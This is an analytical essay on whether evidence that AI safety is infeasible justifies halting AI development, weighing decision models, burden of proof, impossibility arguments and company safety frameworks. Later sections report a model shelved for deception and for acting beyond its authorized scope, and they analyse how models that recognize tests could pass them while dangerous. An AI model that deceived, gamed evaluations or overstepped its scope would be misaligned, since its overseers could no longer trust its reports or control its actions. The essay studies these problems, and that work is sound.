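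In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no useful method exists for predicting whether a highly intelligent system is safe. They claim that such a method would have to be simpler than the system itself, so the system could run it on itself and know the outcome of its own deliberation in advance. But they also claim that no intelligent system can know that outcome for certain before it deliberates.

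The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are doubtful in the sense that matters for safety. Someone who has no idea whether they will accept a job offer can still be nearly certain that they won't kill anyone over it. The argument is also about certainty, whereas a decision based on p needs only a good estimate. The argument should therefore get a fairly low a, however careful its logic.

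Years of failed research are also evidence of infeasibility, but they may be weaker evidence than they feel. A commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post its author no longer endorses, pointed out that problems nobody knows how to solve always look impossible. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a problem is solvable and that, if it is, researchers have a 30% chance of solving it within ten years. A decade of failure would lower the probability that the problem is solvable only to about 74%.

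### Four kinds of infeasibility

"Safety is infeasible" can mean several things, and they call for different responses:

| What is infeasible | What the evidence recommends |
|---|---|
| Safety in principle | Stop for good or accept the risk |
| Safety with one design | Build another design |
| Safety by a deadline | Pause |
| Showing that a system is safe, even if it is | Decide who bears the burden of proof |

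If safety is infeasible in principle, a pause to solve the problem is pointless, because p′ = p and the pause still incurs the loss c. When p is zero, the developer should stop. When success is possible but some risk will always remain, the developer must choose between stopping for good and accepting that risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) calculates the delay in launching a superintelligent system that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today. If safety work makes no progress, it is best either to launch at once or never to launch. In the paper's basic model, launching at once is best for risks up to 95%, and never launching is best at 99%. If future years are discounted by 3% a year, never launching is already best at 50%.

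Evidence against one design is a reason to abandon that design. An impossibility theorem that applies to it is a reason to stop altogether only if every useful alternative has the same defect. Suppose the value of a safe system (V) and the loss from an unsafe one (L) are both 100. If the current design has a 30% chance of being safe, building it has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40. A more restricted system that is half as useful but 90% likely to be safe has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35.

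A deadline is different because more time would help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a country that can delay by 12 months before a rival overtakes it. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the country has at most 30 months to finish. It also caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, and without new safety knowledge the final system's risk would be 57 times the cap. Safety research therefore has to halve the risk almost six times. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. If that research is half as productive, it takes at least 34.4 months, and no plan can satisfy both the cap and the deadline.

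If safety research is productive enough, the delay greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. Near the lowest productivity at which Gan's plan works, that chance is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The inputs come mainly from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these numbers illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the actual risk.

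Faster research can also meet a deadline. One guess, from the post on futile alignment, is that progress grows with the square root of spending. If so, twenty times the money would achieve in five years what would otherwise take 22. That works only if there are enough good researchers to hire.

### Who has to show what

A system may be safe even if nobody can show that it is. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the burden of proof on those who say a system is safe. This rule matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side with the burden of proof then loses the argument.

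An impartial decision-maker who knew p, V and L could apply the threshold directly and wouldn't need the rule. But developers are not impartial. If a company receives all of V but bears only a tenth of L, then with V = L it gains from building whenever p is above 9%, while society gains only when p is above 50%. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that firms in a similar position adopt a risky technology too early. Developers also tend to know more about their systems than anyone else does, so they can usually produce the evidence more easily.

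Choosing a standard for developers to meet is difficult. To escape the undecidability proofs, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would require developers to show that a system can't carry out every possible computation. Even a laptop with enough memory would fail that test. A regulator who demands a proof that a theorem rules out is in effect imposing a permanent ban. A ban may be right when L is large enough, but the regulator should then defend it as a ban. Otherwise, the standard has to be attainable, such as passing tests that a dangerous system would probably fail.

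People who warn of a catastrophe also have a burden of proof, though arguably a lighter one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the greater the possible harm, the less evidence should be needed before others take a warning seriously. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support them when they warned NASA against the launch. The probabilities will often be imprecise and contested, but a decision-maker still has to use them because doing nothing is also a choice.

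An obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by claiming an enormous L. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which it would, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. Halting AI is a harder case because there are plausible mechanisms by which either halting or continuing could lead to disaster. Bostrom mentions that a pause could push development into secret military programs, or let better hardware and algorithms accumulate until progress resumes with a sudden jump. A large L may therefore also count against a badly designed halt.

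### Waiting to find out

A pause is valuable even if it doesn't make the system any safer, provided that someone learns something in the meantime, because a developer can end a pause but can't undo a catastrophe. Suppose V = L = 100, p₀ = 80% and a = 0.3. Building now is worth 12. Now suppose a pause would reveal whether the theorem applies. There is a 70% chance that it doesn't, in which case the developer builds a system worth 60 on average, and a 30% chance that it does, in which case the developer stops and gets 0. The average is 42, so the pause is worth up to 30. The pause formula leaves out this value because it assumes that the developer will build afterward whatever the pause reveals.

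Acemoglu and Lensman examine this motive for waiting across a whole economy. In their model, a new technology can spread to every sector and raises growth, but it may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors couldn't then switch back. In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower that chance to about 8%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back after a disaster.

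In this model, the best plan is to adopt the technology gradually, reaching every sector after about 40 years if it adds 0.6 percentage points to growth and after almost 60 years if it adds 1.8. Faster growth justifies slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a delay matters less when the benefits keep growing for so long. The planner is risk-neutral, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning.

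The model assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast however widely they use the technology. That seems reasonable for some harms, such as misuse that small trials would expose. But an AI system that misbehaves only once it has real power would behave well for many years under restricted use, and those years would be much weaker evidence of safety than the model implies. The model also considers damage of a few times a sector's output, which is far less severe than human extinction.

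Bostrom adds safety tests to one version of his model. The developer initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to the current risk. The developer does best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance. The model would not hold for a system that recognizes tests, because such a system could pass however dangerous it was.

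Developers and regulators may also disagree about how dangerous a system is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that in that case taxing the expected harm fails to produce the best outcome, partly because the regulator can't observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

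### When a rival keeps going

If a rival will build the system anyway, stopping is no longer worth 0. Suppose V = L = 100 whoever builds the system, and a careful developer has a 60% chance of making it safe while its rival has a 40% chance. The careful developer's system has an expected value of 20 and the rival's has an expected value of −20, so the careful developer should proceed.

Now both developers learn of a theorem that has a 50% chance of applying to any such system. Their chances of safety fall to 30% and 20%, and the values fall to −40 and −60. The careful developer still does better by proceeding than by letting the rival go first, but both would now do better with a joint halt, which is worth 0. Evidence of infeasibility can therefore be a strong reason for an agreement to halt without being a reason to halt alone.

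Stopping alone looks better if it also slows the rival. If stopping gave the rival a 50% chance of never finishing, it would be worth −30, which is better than −40. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a rival six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. Once the leader halts, the rival needs 12 months to catch up. But limits on the leader alone can raise the total risk, because they let the rival catch up when both systems are already very capable.

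A joint pause is also harder to maintain the longer it lasts. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the old frontier sooner. The rival's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years. As it falls, each country needs more monitoring to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. A halt based on infeasibility in principle would have to last indefinitely, so it would need either monitoring that stays affordable as computing power grows or a limit on computing power.

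### What success and catastrophe are worth

The largest disagreements concern V and L. Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is close to 1, each doubling of consumption is about equally good. When it is 2 or 3, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, and people who are already well off have little to gain.

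Bostrom's basic calculation compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would eliminate aging and give them 1,400. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below 97.1% is acceptable by this measure.

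Each model's highest acceptable risk equals V/(V + L), which makes it possible to compare them in terms of the threshold for stopping:

| Model | Highest acceptable risk | Implied L | Credence a needed to stop, if p₀ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, γ = 1.01 | 35% | 1.9V | 0.34 |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 4.9% | 19V | 0.04 |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 1.9% | 52V | 0.01 |
| Jones, γ = 2, AI also halves the death rate | 29% | 2.4V | 0.28 |
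| Bostrom, AI adds 20 years of life | 33.3% | 2V | 0.33 |
| Bostrom, AI gives people 1,400 years | 97.1% | 0.03V | 0.97 |

The same theorem could justify stopping at a credence of 1% or fail to justify it at 95%, depending on how much risk AI's benefits make acceptable. Longer life affects the acceptable risk most, because it is measured in the same units as the risk of dying and doesn't lose value the way additional consumption does. For γ = 3, Jones finds that even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 2.6%. Caring more about future generations widens the gap. In one such case, the acceptable risk is 0.9% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged and 91% if AI halves it.

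Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. Houlden's 2024 post adds this option, but its original code searched for the best pause incorrectly, which shows that models used to decide about catastrophes can contain calculation errors too. In August 2025, Houlden reported that, with the code corrected, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Bostrom also counts the harm done by delay, mainly the deaths of people who are waiting, at about 170,000 a day. With 40 years left on average, a person in the model has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of failure and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but the person may die during that year, which reduces their 80% chance of a good outcome by 2.5%, or another 2 points. According to the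 tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is then about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 points while the chance of dying first takes away just over 1 point, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

These results count only people alive now. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that this stance is correct or that he would endorse it overall. If future generations count and could live well without superintelligence, L is enormous compared with V. Waiting would also do much less harm if ordinary medicine found a way to slow aging, and Bostrom accepts that the best launch date might then be decades later.

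Even if only living people count, a costly pause can still be reasonable. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts from how much people value reducing their own risk of death. Avoiding a 1% risk is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of economic output per head. By that measure, a pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point could be worth a year's output, although deaths caused by the delay would have to be weighed against that benefit.

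The decision also depends on whose V and L are used. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Making AI safer may not reduce the overall risk, because such actors might respond by launching sooner.

People who disagree about L can still agree on a pause. Suppose V = 100, p is 80%, and a pause would raise p to 90% but subtract 5 from the expected value. If pausing were not an option, someone who puts L at 25 would build now, and someone who puts it at 600 would stop for good. Both do best by pausing first, which raises the expected value from 75 to 82.5 for the first person and from 0 to 25 for the second. If they became convinced that no pause could raise p, they would no longer agree, and the first would build while the second stopped.

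## What has been proposed and accepted as grounds for halting

A 2023 proposal called for a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that nobody can align AI. It was modeled on the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If the physicists had found that it would, governments would have had a clear reason to secure the world's uranium, look for enrichment plants and punish anyone who built one. A clear enough proof about AI might similarly strengthen regulators against companies and rival states. The prize also seemed cheap to offer, since nobody could collect it if no proof existed. Failed attempts might still show how alignment could work.

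To have the same force, though, a proof about AI would have to predict a disaster, and most impossibility results in AI safety don't.

### Two arguments that nobody can control AI

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully control advanced AI. He points out that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has done this for controlling AI. Engineers, however, often show that something is possible by building it, as the Wright brothers did with powered flight.

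Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps rewriting itself to become more capable, because a method that controlled it would also handle easier systems. But people may be able to control easier systems even if nobody can control the worst case, and Yampolskiy calls a tic-tac-toe program fully controllable. He expects progress to force people to face the worst case eventually. That would be a reason to halt before reaching it, but not to give up all the easier systems.

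He also sets a very high standard. He argues that we can hope at best for safer AI, never 100% safe AI, and that this isn't enough when humanity's existence is at stake. Most people who weigh costs and benefits would accept some risk, so they would need to know how far short of 100% the best system falls.

An argument called substrate-needs convergence predicts disaster from machines that can maintain and replace all their own parts without people. Any control system has to detect what is happening, predict the effects and correct them, and it misses something at each step. Some of the effects it misses will happen to help the machines survive and make more parts, and machines that have those effects will become more common, whatever goals anyone gave them. But the machines need different conditions from people. For example, chipmakers melt silicon at over 1,400°C, a temperature no person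 could survive. The argument concludes that the machines will gradually make the Earth unlivable for people, and one estimate is that this would take less than 500 years.

Critics reply that a capable AI that cared about people would notice the drift and stop it. Defenders answer that no controller can track every effect of its own parts. That is true, but a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady while tracking almost nothing else about the air. The defenders accept that the issue is whether people can achieve as much control as they need. They have measured neither the control people can achieve nor the control they need, so they have identified a possible danger without showing that it is unavoidable.

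### Whether a proof would persuade anyone

The novelist Karl von Wendt, who also makes videos about AI risks, thinks a proof would help but wouldn't change much. It would need assumptions about superintelligence, which people who dismiss today's warnings could also dismiss as science fiction. He imagines a chief executive telling a senator that one assumption of the proof doesn't apply to the company's system and another is pure fantasy.

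The executive could be right, as Bohm was when he built a theory that von Neumann's proof had supposedly excluded. A senator can't easily tell a good reply from an evasive one. But a regulator could ask the company to say in advance which assumption its system violates, and to show that it does. If the company says that its model can't recognize tests, for instance, outside evaluators can check that claim.

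Finding the proof is probably no longer the main difficulty. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark after helping to solve long-open mathematical problems. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a proof obtained via Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People could therefore accept a Lean proof about AI control without trusting the AI that found it.

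But Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from the definitions, and people disagree about those. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty definitions of the control problem and related problems. One requires that even arbitrarily intelligent systems "remain strictly under human control", which a single act of disobedience would violate. Another requires only that systems behave broadly as their operators intend, allowing many exceptions. A correct proof that the strict version is impossible could still leave open whether the looser one is possible. Before offering $10 million, a sponsor would have to get companies and regulators to agree on a definition and to treat proof that it can't be met as a reason to stop. That agreement would settle much of the policy question before anyone wrote a proof.

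### Halting until someone shows that AI is safe

Von Wendt doesn't think a halt needs to wait for a proof. In his version of the nuclear analogy, people already know that the reaction will burn the atmosphere unless they find a way to contain it. They shouldn't start it until they do, and it hardly matters whether containment is possible in principle.

MIRI's call to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem has the same structure. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethal. It adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can still prevent this.

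None of these claims is an impossibility theorem. MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, but better methods might be safe. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky objected to people who declared the problem unsolvable. Such a claim covers every possible design for a mind, so one counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but nobody would solve it in time. His view that a solution is infeasible by a deadline supports a pause that could end.

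But MIRI's one-sentence call gives no way to recognize a solution. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published a more specific statement in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. The 800 signatories included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, according to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, did not sign, although both had signed a 2023 letter that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Russell said this was because investors won't tolerate anyone who has second thoughts.

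Scientists can reach a consensus on safety even where a guarantee may be impossible. They agree that vaccines are safe enough to use without proof that every patient will be unharmed. Requiring consensus would also give an impossibility proof an appropriate role. If most researchers concluded from a theorem that no superintelligence could be safe, the consensus would never form and the ban would stay. If the theorem ruled out only certainty about safety, they could still agree that the risk was low enough.

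They would have to decide how low that is. Russell cites acceptable risks as low as one in a billion and says that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Testing alone can hardly establish a rate of one in a billion, so a consensus at that level would have to rest mostly on understanding how the system works. The word "broad" also leaves it unclear whether the ban should end if 90% of researchers agreed that a system was safe and the rest expected it to kill everyone.

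### Preparing for harm instead

Großmann argues that even a perfectly aligned system can do damage through its effects on society, and would rather prepare for harm than wait for a solution. If software sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime, they record more crime there, and the software sends even more police. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

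AI can also remove the effort that protects institutions. An office that reads public comments can cope because writing hundreds of them takes people a long time. AI agents can write that many in minutes, and each comment may be acceptable by itself. In Großmann's view, a developer who checks only how a model responds to individual requests would miss this problem.

Großmann therefore recommends assessing effects on society during training, monitoring them after release, and repeatedly deciding which uses to restrict. If agents begin to flood a public service, the developers and the institution should deal with it together. People who deploy agents or give them resources should remain identifiable and responsible for what the agents do. For agents that share computing power or memory, Großmann cites a proposal to test whether rules, monitoring and penalties prevent overuse, and whether the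 system recovers from failures.

These measures suit harms that people can notice and correct, but they couldn't reverse human extinction. Großmann answers such objections by arguing that nobody can list the catastrophic risks in advance, because small changes can combine and cross unseen thresholds. That seems at least as good an argument for slowing down as for resilience. The two approaches are also compatible, since a halt to new models would leave the existing ones in use, and offices would still need a way to handle floods of comments. The disagreement is mainly about where limited money and political attention should go.

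Another response to impossibility is to let AI systems restrain each other. PulseAugur's *AI alignment is mathematically impossible, scientists find*, a summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes a proposed ecosystem of varied agents with partly overlapping goals. Some experiments Großmann cites suggest this could go wrong. In one, agents shared a cooperative goal, but private communication could lead them to pursue conflicting goals and perform worse as a group. In another, changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially change their collective decision, even with identical models and prompts. Anyone relying on such an ecosystem would therefore have to test the whole group.

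### What companies have said would stop them

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a pessimistic scenario in which safety is unsolvable because people can't control a system that is much more capable than they are, or give it values. In that scenario, it says, nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic would gather as much evidence as possible that safety methods can't prevent a catastrophe, and raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could act. If the problem looked extremely hard but not hopeless, the response could be to halt AI progress while safety research continued.

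This is the clearest case of a developer accepting infeasibility as a reason to stop. Anthropic treats unsolvability as something researchers might discover empirically, so its condition for stopping doesn't require a theorem. But the document doesn't say how much evidence would be enough, and warns that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot. Anthropic would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging evidence against its own business.

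The developers' safety frameworks are more concrete, though they focus more on what a model can do than on whether anyone can make it safe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, including "High" and "Critical", the highest. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

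The phrase "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on the developer, since OpenAI acted before anyone had shown that the danger was real. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) now says that GPT-6 Astra does meet the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Crossing the highest threshold delayed work and led to stronger safeguards, but OpenAI still released the model on September 3. Such a framework would stop a model permanently only if the company concluded that no adequate safeguard was possible.

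Some people in the AI industry want governments to help control the pace of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

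David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to their own advantage. The objection has some force, because a large company can afford evaluators and legal staff more easily than a small rival can. But companies could gain from the rules whether or not the danger is real. Separately, a fixed sixty-day wait helps only if someone uses it to learn something, and the government would still need to say what finding would justify blocking a training run.

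### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had released 25 days earlier. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

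OpenAI had planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from October. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorized and one of how it reported what it had done during a task.

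The decision stopped little beyond that one release. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would investigate the failures, improve its monitoring and use the same base model for further research. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, another model from the same generation, and includes tests of whether that model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after the cancellation.

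| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Evidence or condition |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced a pause in some internal work on Astra | It could not rule out Critical cyber capability |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber capability, with stronger protections |
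| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on two evaluations |
| November 17 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical for cybersecurity, High for AI self-improvement |

The account of the restart comes from OpenAI, which was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the time. The November ratings come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

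None of these accounts mentions an impossibility theorem, and one probably could not have helped. Rice's theorem and the limits on testing apply equally to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had released one and was deciding about the other, so it needed evidence that distinguished them. The two evaluations provided some by showing a problem with one model. Such a problem is a reason to fix that model or build another, and OpenAI continued both kinds of work.

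The theorems about testing matter more for what came next. A model that recognizes a test may behave well in order to pass, but it usually has no reason to fail deliberately. Bad results on a deception test are therefore stronger evidence than good ones. Suppose that 30% of candidate models are too deceptive to release, that the tests catch 80% of those, and that every acceptable model passes. About 8% of the models that pass will still be too deceptive. If models learn to recognize the tests and the share caught falls to 20%, that figure rises to about 26%, even though the developer sees fewer failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation called "blocker deception", but a good score on it would not show whether the model had recognized the test.

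Russell welcomed the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. "I think it's about time", he told The Information in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In the same interview, he called perfect alignment unattainable and said he regretted the term "value alignment", which he first used in 2014. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he thinks the term leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, and that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. He argues that giving a machine a fixed goal worked in laboratories, where a robot could do little besides drive to the elevator or greet a visitor. In the outside world, a fixed goal can backfire, as it did for King Midas, who couldn't eat after he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

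Russell's alternative, from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), is a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and so has a reason to ask. It doesn't need a complete account of human values, which behavior and feedback can't supply. GPT-6.1 Astra tended to do the opposite and go ahead without asking. OpenAI could measure that tendency without first deciding whether perfect alignment was possible.
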